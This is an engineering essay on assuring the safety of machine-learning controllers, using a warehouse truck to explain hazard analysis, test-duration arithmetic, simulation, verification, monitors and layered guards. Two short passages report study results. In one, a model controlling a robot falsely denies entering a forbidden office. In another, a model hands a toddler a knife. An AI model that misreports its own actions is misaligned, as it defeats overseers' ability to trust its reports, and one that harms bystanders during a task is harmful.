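*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses the training process instead of the model. It divides the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the model in use, and lists what can go wrong at each one. If a data request goes out late, for example, the training data may come from the wrong season. The truck's model might then be trained on summer images with the loading doors open and used in winter, when it is darker and people wear heavy coats. The suggested remedy is to specify the season, time of day and place in the request. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also lists process-level FMEA, but Schmitt and colleagues found little guidance in it on how to carry one out. A follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), reports extensions to the method made after practical use.

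In this kind of FMEA, the team rates each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the ratings to set priorities. The product can rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. On scales of 1 to 10, mislabelled kneeling workers might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 and blurred images that cause needless stops 3 × 6 × 4 = 72, so the team would deal with the needless stops first. Machine designers should look at severity separately, because of the ISO 12100 rule on the most severe harm.

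### Harm without a fault

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains the reasoning behind ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for cases in which a system causes harm although nothing has broken. A trained model has insufficiencies, which are permanent weaknesses in its performance. An insufficiency stays hidden until some feature of the input, called a triggering condition, makes the model produce an error. The error can cause harm if no later processing step corrects it.

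On the truck, the cause might be a training set with few kneeling people, which leaves the detector poor at recognising low shapes. One afternoon, low sun shines through the loading door onto a worker kneeling beside a pallet. The detector reports a clear aisle, a filter that smooths out brief errors fails to correct it, and the planner keeps the truck at speed. A technician examining the truck afterwards would find every part in working order.

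Separating the weakness from the trigger gives the analyst two ways to prevent the accident. The developers can collect more images of kneeling people, or the warehouse can hang a curtain over the door. ISO 21448 does not apply to warehouse trucks, but machine makers can use the same reasoning, because ISO 12100 already calls for them to look for hazards that arise when a machine works as intended.

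Burton writes the requirement on the model as a contract:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input i

A(i) means that input i meets the assumptions about the operating conditions, M(i) is the system's output for that input, and G is the guarantee the output must satisfy. Nobody can prove that the output satisfies G for every possible image, so ISO 21448 calls for a numerical acceptance criterion. In Burton's version, G must hold with at least a stated probability among inputs that meet the assumptions, weighted by how often each input occurs.

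### From a hazard to requirements on data and model

"Detect a pedestrian" is too vague for such a contract. Burton says developers must define what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the model must still detect one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate.

For the truck, the last figure follows from the stopping calculation. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and a worker walking towards the truck first becomes visible at 6 m. The truck must start its emergency stop by the time the worker is 4.55 m away, so it has 1.45 m to spare. The gap closes at 3.6 m/s, or 0.36 m per image, so the spare distance covers four intervals between images. The first interval may pass before the camera takes its first picture of the worker, so the detector can miss at most three images in a row.

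The requirement has to limit runs of misses, because a limit on the average miss rate would not be enough. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so whatever hides the worker in one will probably hide the worker in the next. A detector that misses 1% of images would therefore probably miss four in a row far more often than once in 100 million times, which would be the rate if the misses were independent.

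AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, organises the rest of the work. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published this guidance in 2021 at the University of York. It has six stages, and at each one the developers write down an argument and the evidence for it:

1. **Scope.** The developers take the system's safety requirements from the hazard analysis and decide which ones the model must help to meet. Here, the truck must begin to brake before a person is within 4.55 m.
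2. **Requirements on the model.** They translate this into performance, such as no more than three misses in a row, and robustness, meaning that the performance must hold across the stated light, clothing and postures.
3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the truck, this calls for images from the height of its own camera, in every posture and light level, with correct labels and enough kneeling people among the walking ones.
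4. **Model learning.** They train the model, record why they chose its design and test it during development.
5. **Verification.** They check the model against the requirements with data that played no part in development.
6. **Deployment.** They integrate the model into the truck and check that the assumptions about the warehouse hold in use.

An assessor can then trace a batch of images back to the worker kneeling in the aisle. AMLAS starts from hazards already identified for the system, so if the STPA table omits kneeling workers, the requirements and the data will probably omit them too. Tracing the data in this way does not show whether tests can confirm that a model meets such requirements.

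### What published analyses have found

Senczyszyn and colleagues applied STPA to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They trained the drone by reinforcement learning for 20 million time steps, then divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their published results cover obstacle avoidance. The drone got past a single tree every time in still air and in a 2.25 m/s wind. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded 90% of the time. The team attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength, and concluded that training had included too little wind.

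They considered the drone safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind up to 4.5 m/s, but their own analysis does not support this. They defined coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did so even in still air with one tree. At 4.5 m/s it also failed one attempt in twenty. They planned further training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but did not publish the results. It is also unclear how much STPA contributed, because an engineer who tested the drone in wind without it would have seen the same decline.

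*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Road vehicles were the most common subject, and seven papers dealt with collaborative robots, groups of mobile robots or cranes. All 31 derived safety requirements or similar recommendations, but only four also derived test cases. Only two analysed how developers built the system as well as how it operated, so most of this work leaves out the stages where a learned controller acquires its faults.

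*UniSTPA* (2025) extends the analysis further into development. It covers end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, and traces their unsafe commands to data quality, labelling and network design. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a medical robot because accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly.

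The evidence on which method finds more is weak. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison made, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are STPA's leading advocates, and the comparisons they cite are presentations from their own workshops. The 2023 survey also introduces an extended version, DeepSTPA, and compares it with an earlier STPA of an automatic emergency brake. DeepSTPA added causes that arise during development, such as a reward function that leaves out secondary goals. Its developers rated its coverage "comprehensive" and that of plain STPA "partial", but found it slower and harder to use. They did not support these ratings with a count of hazards or a check against real accidents.

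Researchers from the same group had preferred HAZOP a year earlier because it was easier to carry out and explain. A useful test, which none of these comparisons includes, would be to give independent teams the same machine with a learned controller and compare the hazards they list with what later went wrong in service.

### Whether anyone can foresee enough

Critics of this approach can object that nobody can list in advance all the ways a learned controller may act. The truck's camera can produce more distinct images than anyone could examine, and the National Academies expect new kinds of objects to appear even within the defined operating conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that their method is not guaranteed to find every loss scenario.

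A defender would reply that hazard analysis needs the hazardous outcomes and their causes, not a list of behaviours. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten system-level hazards, and they analyse human pilots with the same four kinds of unsafe control action, without listing everything a pilot might think. The unsafe control action "Continue at speed with a person less than 4.55 m ahead" covers every image that could lead to that command, including images nobody has anticipated.

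The reply works well for outcomes on a machine like the truck, which has few commands and a known workplace. It works less well for a household robot, because there are too many harmful combinations of objects to list, as with output bounds. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this applies only to the classification, and the analyst still has to think of the situations in which a command would be unsafe.

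The reply is weakest on causes, which the developers have to find and remove if the truck relies on the model. An analyst who listed darkness, dust and glare but did not think of vests would write no requirement about clothing, so nobody would collect the images or run the test. Even if the model fails during testing, the developers may not learn why, because Senczyszyn and colleagues can identify only statistical links between conditions and failures.

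More structure helps to some extent. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal way to write scenarios so that reviewers can find gaps. An earlier version, *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2023), also aims to make the result depend less on who does the analysis. Such a structure could help a reviewer notice that nobody had considered delayed feedback. It would be less likely to make anyone think of the vests, because that requires knowledge of the training images and the warehouse.

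To meet a numerical acceptance criterion, the analyst needs to know both the causes and how often each triggering condition occurs. Burton acknowledges that nobody can fully describe the distribution of these conditions for a complex system. Suppose the truck's detector misses half the people in white overalls and nobody else. If one person in 1,000 wears them, it misses 0.05% of people. If the warehouse hires temporary staff and the share rises to one in ten, the same detector misses 5%.

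## Evidence for claims about behaviour

Suppose the truck's developers find that their person detector misses people in white overalls, so they collect more images and retrain it. They must then show that the new version misses people rarely enough. They could drive the truck among real people, simulate the encounters, prove properties of the network mathematically, or add a monitor that warns when an input is unlike the training data. Trials and simulations both produce a count of failures, which supports a weaker claim than most people expect.

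### How long a test has to run

Let λ be the average number of dangerous failures per hour. If failures occur independently and λ stays constant, a machine gets through T hours without a failure with probability e^(−λT). A failure-free test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ if a machine with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

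PL d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. To show this by testing, the developers need about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one truck running continuously.

| Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Performance level | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | a | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| 10⁻⁵ | b | 300,000 | 34 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 million | 114 |
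| 10⁻⁶ | d | 3 million | 342 |
| 10⁻⁷ | e | 30 million | 3,420 |

Makers of conventional safety functions can calculate the failure rate from data on each component instead of testing the whole system. Developers of a trained network have no comparable data on its parts, so they have to test the whole network.

One failure during the test raises the test time required for PL d from 3 million hours to 4.7 million, and a second raises it to 6.3 million. Even a truck with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times better than PL d requires, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million hours.

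The calculation for encounters with people is similar. If the detector misses a proportion p of the people it meets, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so a thousand failure-free encounters show only that the detector misses fewer than about 0.3% of people. At 20 encounters an hour, that still allows 0.06 misses an hour, or one every 17 hours. That rate is 60,000 times the upper limit of PL d, and the developers would need 60 million failure-free encounters to bring the bound down to the limit.

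These figures are also valid only if the encounters are independent. If 20 workers each walk past the truck 50 times, the test covers a thousand encounters but only 20 people. If misses depend mainly on a person's appearance, the test is closer to a sample of 20, and the detector could still miss about 14% of people. Burton adds that a measured failure rate is calculated as if all tested inputs were equally likely, although a network's failures cluster around particular conditions. The measured rate is therefore only a proxy for the rate in service.

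### What fleets, weighted tests and earlier evidence recover

A hundred trucks that each work 4,000 hours a year would collect 3 million hours in seven and a half years, and a thousand trucks would need nine months. All of them must run the same version of the model, in conditions like those the claim covers, and somebody must notice every failure. The last condition is hard to meet, because when a truck fails to detect a worker who happens to step aside, the failure leaves no trace.

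The maker could let a conventional scanner control the trucks while the learned detector runs alongside it with no control over them. Reviewers would check the images from every time the scanner stopped a truck but the detector reported a clear aisle. This avoids exposing people to an unproven detector for years. It works less well for a planner, because the way a planner drives affects which encounters occur.

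A fleet average can also hide a dangerous site. If a hundred warehouses have equal traffic and all the misses occur in one of them, the workers there face a hundred times the average rate.

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by concentrating them on dangerous conditions and correcting for this afterwards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the report known as TR 5469, mentions it as a way to construct test scenarios. The estimated failure rate is

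p̂ = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ·fᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if the detector failed in test i and 0 if it did not. The weight wᵢ is how often the condition occurs in service, divided by how often it occurs in the test.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a kneeling worker in low sun. The developers simulate 10,000 encounters and use this condition in half of them, so each of those tests has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The detector misses the worker in 50 of those tests and never fails otherwise. The estimated miss rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million encounters. With ordinary sampling, the developers would need to simulate about 50 million encounters to see 50 misses.

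Even with no misses in 5,000 ordinary encounters, the failure rate in ordinary conditions could still be as high as about 0.06%, which is 600 times the estimate. Importance sampling is therefore a very efficient way to measure a danger the developers already know about, but it reveals little about dangers they have not thought of. The result also depends on the figure of one in 10,000, since misses become ten times as common if kneeling workers in low sun do.

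Earlier evidence can shorten a test too. Suppose the engineers are 80% sure, from the record of a similar detector, that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, and think there is a 20% chance that it is 10⁻⁶ or more. After T failure-free hours, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the bad case at no more than

0.2·e^(−T/10⁶) / (0.2·e^(−T/10⁶) + 0.8·e^(−T/10⁷))

The engineers' doubt falls to 5% after about 1.7 million hours of testing, compared with 3 million hours without the earlier evidence. If they had been 95% sure at the start, they would not have needed a test. An assessor would therefore spend more time on the basis for their initial 80% confidence than on the test.

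#### Why retraining may void the count

Retraining undermines the evidence from the previous version's record. ISO/IEC warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect what the model has learned about others. For example, the new images of white overalls could make the truck's detector worse at recognising people in dark coats. The previous version's operating hours count as evidence for the new version only if the developers can show that the new version is no worse in any situation that matters.

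Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and look for people whom only the new version misses. If there are none in a million encounters, retraining has added fewer than about 3 misses per million. This bound is useful, but it is 60 times the rate that PL d allows at 20 encounters an hour, which is one miss in 20 million.

New models appear faster than makers can easily collect such evidence. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that nine of the top ten robot control policies in a ranking were less than three months old. A maker who switched models every three months would need nearly 1,400 machines running day and night to collect 3 million hours on each model.

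### What robots achieve now

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

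The average hides large differences between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model reliably loaded the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Even the perfect scores are weak evidence of reliability, because ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

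Physical trials include things that simulators leave out, such as slipping grippers and slow computers. They support a claim about behaviour in service only if the trial conditions resemble those in service. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the AI data company Toloka, compares ways of controlling a real two-armed robot in fixed set-ups. GPT-6 Astra, working directly from camera images, succeeded in 90% of attempts on the harder object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When the model could only choose among ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on an easier test. A model's performance can therefore depend heavily on how engineers connect it to the machine. Each episode of direct control cost about $5, so a trial of 60 million episodes would cost $300 million.

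Google DeepMind has tested its models in a factory. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. A humanoid robot used it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, while a second model kept track of the workflow. The success rate was 96%.

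DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 80% to 99.9%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 95% to 97%.

| Task | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated humanoid | 61% |
| Ten tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 | Simulated humanoid | 43% |
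| Selecting objects, GPT-6 Astra | Real robot, fixed set-up | 90% |
| Sorting car parts, Gemini Robotics 2.5 with a second model | Real humanoid, production lines | 96% |
| Closing a toolbox lid, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | DeepMind's own tests | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | DeepMind's own tests | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | DeepMind's own tests | 52% |

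The last three rows come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), which also reports that the earlier model never managed to close the lid or sweep up the rubbish. Progress is fast more generally. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best policy now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier.

A 4% failure rate still means 40,000 failures in a million attempts, while the truck's detector may miss one person in 20 million. The first rate is 800,000 times the second, but the two rates measure different things.

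### Failing a task and causing harm

Task scores do not measure harm. A robot that leaves the laundry on the chair has failed its task without hurting anyone. In the humanoid test, pouring water through a coffee dripper counts as a success if the robot spills no more than 5%, even if the water is hot and the spill lands on somebody's hand.

The 96% success rate for sorting car parts therefore doesn't bound the injury rate in either direction. Most of the 4% of failures may be brackets placed in the wrong container, and a robot that placed every bracket correctly could still hit a worker who reached into the bin. To measure that risk, the maker would have to count contacts with people and divide by the number of times somebody came within the robot's reach. The walking task in the humanoid test comes closer to measuring this kind of risk because the robot had to reach its goal without moving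 a package, which every model did in every episode.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful behaviour directly by testing five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, which a test that only counted deliveries would have recorded as successes.

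The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of what would happen in a home. The comparison between the two formats is more useful. The researchers attribute many of the failures to the models not understanding their surroundings, which a written scenario describes for them. A maker who tested a robot's language model only in writing could therefore badly overestimate its safety.

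DeepMind has a benchmark of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. These percentages do not give a failure rate in service, because attackers choose their requests and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts.

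### Simulation

Simulation lets the developers test encounters that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a rack. ISO/IEC lists other advantages: the simulator records exactly where every person is, so nobody has to label the images, and developers can inject faults in combinations they could not produce on a real machine.

Using simulator tests as evidence assumes that the model behaves in the simulator as it would on the machine. The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested strayed much further on real ground than in simulation, because the simulator left out wheel slip and delays. For a neural network that uses camera images, unrealistic shadows or skin in the simulated images could matter just as much.

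Developers can check how well the simulator matches reality by repeating some simulated scenarios on the real machine. Suppose the truck's detector misses no one in a million simulated encounters, which limits its miss rate in the simulator to 3 in a million. The developers then stage 200 of those encounters in the warehouse and get the same result each time. The simulator could still be wrong in up to 1.5% of encounters, 5,000 times the miss rate they wanted to show. Not every disagreement would hide a missed person, but the developers can reduce this uncertainty only by running more real trials, not more simulations.

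ISO/IEC recommends running the same scenarios at several levels, first with a model of the system, then its real software, and then its real hardware connected to a simulated world. This would reveal a detector that passes on a powerful workstation but responds too slowly on the truck's own computer. The simulator needs to match only the conditions in which the machine will work. If the truck never runs at night, its simulated cameras don't need to be accurate in the dark.

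Some physical tests need far fewer repetitions than tests of the detector. ISO/IEC contrasts a stopping function, which engineers can validate with repeated measurements on site, with person detection, which needs a large test database. A stopping test measures a distance, so it shows how far the result is from the limit. If 20 stops from 2.0 m/s average 1.80 m with a standard deviation of 0.02 m, the calculated limit of 1.93 m is 6.5 standard deviations above the mean. Finding 20 people out of 20 does not show how close the detector came to missing one.

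### Proofs about a network

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof that covers every input in a stated range. A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works. Suppose it converts the distance d to the nearest obstacle, in metres, into a speed command in m/s:

- h₁ = max(0, d − 0.5)
- h₂ = max(0, d − 2.5)
- speed = h₁ − h₂

The engineers want to prove that the commanded speed never exceeds 2.0 m/s for any distance from 0 to 10 m. The quickest method is to calculate the range of each unit separately. h₁ lies between 0 and 9.5 and h₂ between 0 and 7.5, so the commanded speed lies between −7.5 and 9.5 m/s. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same distance.

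Splitting the range at 2.5 m solves the problem. Up to that distance, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 2.0, so the speed is at most 2.0 m/s. Beyond it, the speed is (d − 0.5) − (d − 2.5), which is exactly 2.0 m/s. The proof needs two cases because h₂ can be on or off. A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verification software can rule out many cases early, but large vision networks have far too many units for this to be enough.

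The proof assumes that the sensor measures distance correctly and that the engineers chose the right property. For a camera network, engineers can't express "recognise every person" as a property that can be checked, so they have to state a substitute, such as that the output stays the same if the pixels change by less than a certain amount. Even this substitute is often false. According to the National Academies, networks on RobustBench, a public test of resistance to deliberate image changes, had not got much above 70% accuracy under attack by 2025. Each successful attack is a counterexample, so robustness cannot be proved for that image.

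Proofs about a network's behaviour work best when the network is small and its inputs and outputs are measured quantities. For such networks, engineers can often enforce the same property with a conventional limit outside the network, which stays in force when the network is retrained. A proof can still be useful if it shows that the network will rarely trigger the limit.

### Monitors that watch the model

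A run-time monitor checks the model's inputs or its confidence for signs that the current output is unreliable, so that the machine can slow down or hand over to a backup controller. It helps only if it raises an alarm when the model is wrong.

An input monitor compares what the sensors receive with the training data. ISO/IEC cautions that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when there are many variables. For example, the training images might include many kneeling workers and many scenes with low sun, but no kneeling workers in low sun. A monitor that checked posture and brightness separately would not flag that combination.

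In a well-calibrated network, about 80% of the detections with a confidence score of 0.8 are correct, as Burton explains. But ISO/IEC notes that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, including on inputs that differ only slightly from familiar ones. If the detector misses a person entirely, there may be no score to check. Developers can instead train several networks and treat disagreement as a warning, although networks trained on the same images may all miss the same person.

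The monitor also has to be very sensitive without raising many false alarms. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the monitor would have to catch 99.995% of those misses to bring the rate down to one in 20 million. The camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that raised a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary images would interrupt the truck up to 36 times an hour. That is up to three times the 12 stops an hour that could tempt workers to mute the scanner.

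A gentler response makes false alarms less disruptive. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, and say it should slow down and move closer until it can. The truck could do the same by treating every object it is unsure about as a person who might walk towards it. Each false alarm would then delay the truck but would not require a restart.

Asking the model what it did is not a reliable check. In tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. If a robot must stay out of certain rooms, its maker should check the robot's position with a separate sensor.

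### The verification problems in TR 5469

In 2024, ISO/IEC listed five problems that make learned components harder to verify than ordinary software. Engineers have since made the most progress on test coverage, some on the lack of a specification, and little on the other three.

The first problem is that the model has no written specification, so nobody can trace a given behaviour to a requirement. Newer methods, including the failure analysis of the training process by Schmitt and colleagues and the version of STPA by Senczyszyn and colleagues, help developers write down what the model must not do and connect it to the data. However, these methods do not supply a checkable definition of a person in an image.

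In conventional safety software, engineers usually give each risk its own countermeasure and test it separately. Developers also lack this option with a network, because the images that teach it to recognise kneeling workers affect the same parameters as all its other training images. ISO/IEC suggests redesigning the system so that the risk no longer depends on the model, though this still leaves developers unable to test the effect of those images in isolation.

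Limited test coverage is less of a problem now that developers can test many more situations. The humanoid benchmark changes the room, lighting, layout and objects in every scene, and DeepMind tested its robot model on more than 200 real tasks. But testers of ordinary software can also use the structure of the code to find untested parts. Networks have no structure that corresponds to the problem in this way, so their testers cannot tell how many important scenes they have left out.

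The fourth problem is unpredictability. A frozen network may be deterministic, yet its output can seem random to an engineer who has no practical way to work it out in advance. A higher success rate means fewer failures, but it does not show which attempts will fail. Heat maps of a network's inner layers can help engineers understand a decision, but ISO/IEC warns that these maps alone cannot justify a safety claim, because other layers may change the result.

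Drift, the fifth problem, means evidence can go out of date even when the model stays the same. The National Academies distinguish three causes of mismatch between training and service: gaps in the training data, differences between simulation and reality, and rare cases that become common. General-purpose models may cope better with new surroundings, since the humanoid test used scenes the models had not practised in, but a maker still has to find out whether a particular machine has become less safe.

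Regular checks can quickly reveal a large rise in the share of people the truck's detector misses, but not a rise that still leaves misses very rare. If new clothing raises the miss rate to 5%, reviewers who check 59 encounters, or about three hours of driving, have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. If the rate rises from one in 20 million to one in 2 million, they would have to check 6 million encounters for the same chance, which would take one truck 34 years of continuous driving.

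## Choosing and combining the approaches

Many machines need both approaches, because a bound does not prevent every kind of harm, and tests can seldom show that a learned controller errs as rarely as a performance level requires. Designers therefore have to choose for each hazard separately. A single truck may have an enforced speed limit, a learned detector that slows it near people, and a rail that keeps people out of its path.

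### Four questions for each hazard

The procedure below does not come from a standard.

1. **Can a measurement give warning before the harm happens?** The designers need a physical quantity, such as speed, distance or gas concentration, and a value at which there is still time to act.
2. **Does a safe state exist, and can the machine reach it in time?**
3. **Can conventional sensors measure the quantity?**
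4. **Can the machine still do useful work within the limit?**

If all four answers are yes, the designers can bound the hazard. The table shows what to do after a no.

| Answer | Result | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement gives warning | Behaviour claim, or redesign if tests cannot support the claim | The planner leaves a drum of solvent beside a heater |
| No safe state in time | Redesign | A worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead |
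| Conventional sensors are not enough | Both: a conventional limit acts on a learned sensor, with a behaviour claim for the sensor | The truck must keep further from people than from pallets |
| The limit prevents useful work | Both: a looser bound limits the harm and a behaviour claim covers the rest; or redesign | The cautious envelope slows the truck for every rack |

Fences, gearing and other passive limits do not have to detect anything or act in time. Designers who use one only need to check whether it withstands the worst the machine can do and whether the machine can still do its job with the limit in place.

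Before accepting a behaviour claim, designers should calculate how much testing it needs. If the detector may miss one person in 10,000, about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss are enough for 95% confidence. If it may miss only one in 20 million, testing is impractical and the designers should probably change the machine instead. Limiting the truck's speed can make the claim easier to support, because each miss then does less harm and a higher miss rate may be acceptable.

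Redesign means changing the machine or its use and then asking the four questions again. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings on a road with other traffic but not on its own isolated track.

A safety monitor can reduce a machine's useful work without stopping it entirely. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes measuring the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost. Suppose a scanner reduces the number of people a truck would hit from ten a year to one, but its stops take up 10% of the truck's working time. The safety added is nine collisions prevented a year, the remaining hazard is one collision a year, and the availability lost is 10%.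 A maker who reports only the nine prevented collisions leaves out the remaining danger and the lost working time, which might lead workers to switch the scanner off.

### Controls outside and inside the model

Around the start of 2025, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York announced a white paper on the growing trend of discussing AI risks in terms of guardrails. These controls are extrinsic if they act from outside the model, like a speed monitor, and intrinsic if they are part of the model, like additional training. No fixed ranking of controls suits every machine. A fence may be the best control for a robot that never needs to leave its cell, but it won't work for a truck that has to drive among people.

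Extrinsic controls resemble the output-bounded approach and intrinsic controls resemble the behaviour-based approach, but the categories do not match exactly. A second neural network that checks the truck's planner is extrinsic, yet anyone who relies on it has to predict its behaviour. A network whose last layer cannot produce a speed command above 2.0 m/s has an intrinsic control that limits the command with certainty, but this limit is part of the model and could be lost when somebody replaces the network.

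Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish approaches by how much credit the safety argument gives to the AI. Their spectrum runs from arguments that give the AI no credit and rely on conventional guards to arguments that rely fully on careful training and testing of the AI. They call a machine "assuredly guarded" only if its guards use no AI to perceive the surroundings or choose an action. This test matches the distinction between bounding and predicting more closely than the position of the control does.

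### Three machines

The table shows the procedure applied to a fenced robot that uses learned grasping to stack cartons on pallets, the truck in shared aisles, and a legged robot that takes spoken instructions.

| Machine | Hazard | Result | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palletising robot | Arm hits somebody | Bound: fence, and a gate that stops the arm when it opens | Somebody is inside at restart or has bypassed the gate |
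| Palletising robot | Arm throws a carton | Bound: fence built for the worst throw | A carton is heavier than assumed |
| Palletising robot | Stack collapses outside the cell | Both: conventional check of height and lean; behaviour claim for hidden damage | A crushed carton inside a straight stack |
| Truck | Speeding or tipping | Bound: limits on speed, steering and fork height | Worn brakes, a wet floor or an unusual load |
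| Truck | Hits a person in the aisle | Both: scanner stops the truck; learned detector slows it earlier | The detector misses somebody who is walking towards the truck |
| Truck | Person steps out from behind a rack | Redesign: rails and a lower speed | Somebody climbs over a rail |
| Legged robot | Falls on somebody | Redesign: separate area, or wheels | Somebody enters the area |
| Legged robot | Arm hits or squeezes somebody | Bound: limits on arm speed and force | A sharp or hot object in the gripper |
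| Legged robot | Carries out a dangerous instruction | Redesign: fixed list of tasks and objects; otherwise a behaviour claim | Wrong task from the list, or wrong contents in an approved container |

Bounds control most of the palletising robot's hazards, so its maker can retrain the grasping model fairly freely. The fence height still has to be calculated. Suppose the arm can move a 15 kg carton at 4 m/s and loses its grip at a height of 2 m while moving upwards. The carton rises another 0.8 m and could clear a 2 m fence, so the cell needs a higher fence, a roof or a slower arm. The stack is a harder problem because it can injure somebody after it leaves the cell. A conventional sensor can detect whether the stack leans, but not whether the robot crushed a carton in the bottom layer.

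For the truck, the choice of approach depends largely on the speed its maker wants. With a scanner field of 1.93 m, the truck can stop from 2.0 m/s for somebody who stands still. If a worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s and the learned detector misses them, the truck brakes too late and hits them at about 1.6 m/s, with about 1,300 J, so misses must be very rare. If the maker lowered the truck's speed to 0.87 m/s, the same field would let it stop in time for the walking worker too. The maker would then need no claim about the detector for this hazard, but the truck would take 69 seconds instead of 30 to drive down a 60 m aisle.

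Neither the scanner nor the detector helps with a worker who is still hidden behind a rack. If rails prevent people from stepping out less than 3 m ahead of the truck, the truck can pass the opening at 1.38 m/s and still stop for someone walking towards it.

The legged robot needs the most redesign. Suppose it is 1.7 m tall, takes two seconds to sit down safely, and stops walking as soon as somebody approaches. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. Adding the robot's height gives 4.9 m, the distance at which it has to start sitting down. That keeps a circle of about 75 m² clear around it, which few shared workplaces could spare. The designers can limit the force of the arms, but limiting the legs could cause a fall, because the robot may need its full strength to recover from a stumble. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that an immediate stop can be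 dangerous while a robot is supporting a person or holding something hazardous, and even sitting down may be unsafe in those cases.

Spoken instructions add the problem Khlaaf describes, that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess. If the maker restricts the robot to twenty tasks with approved objects, the analyst can examine each task, as with a planner that picks from stored routes. If the robot mishears an instruction, it can then only choose the wrong task from the list. If customers want a robot that follows any instruction, the maker needs a behaviour claim about what the robot will refuse, and the tests available so far support only weak claims of that kind.

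### When two layers count as two

Designers who credit two layers together multiply the layers' failure probabilities, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic and see no feasible way to confirm independence, although testing can support modest confidence and reveal signs of dependence.

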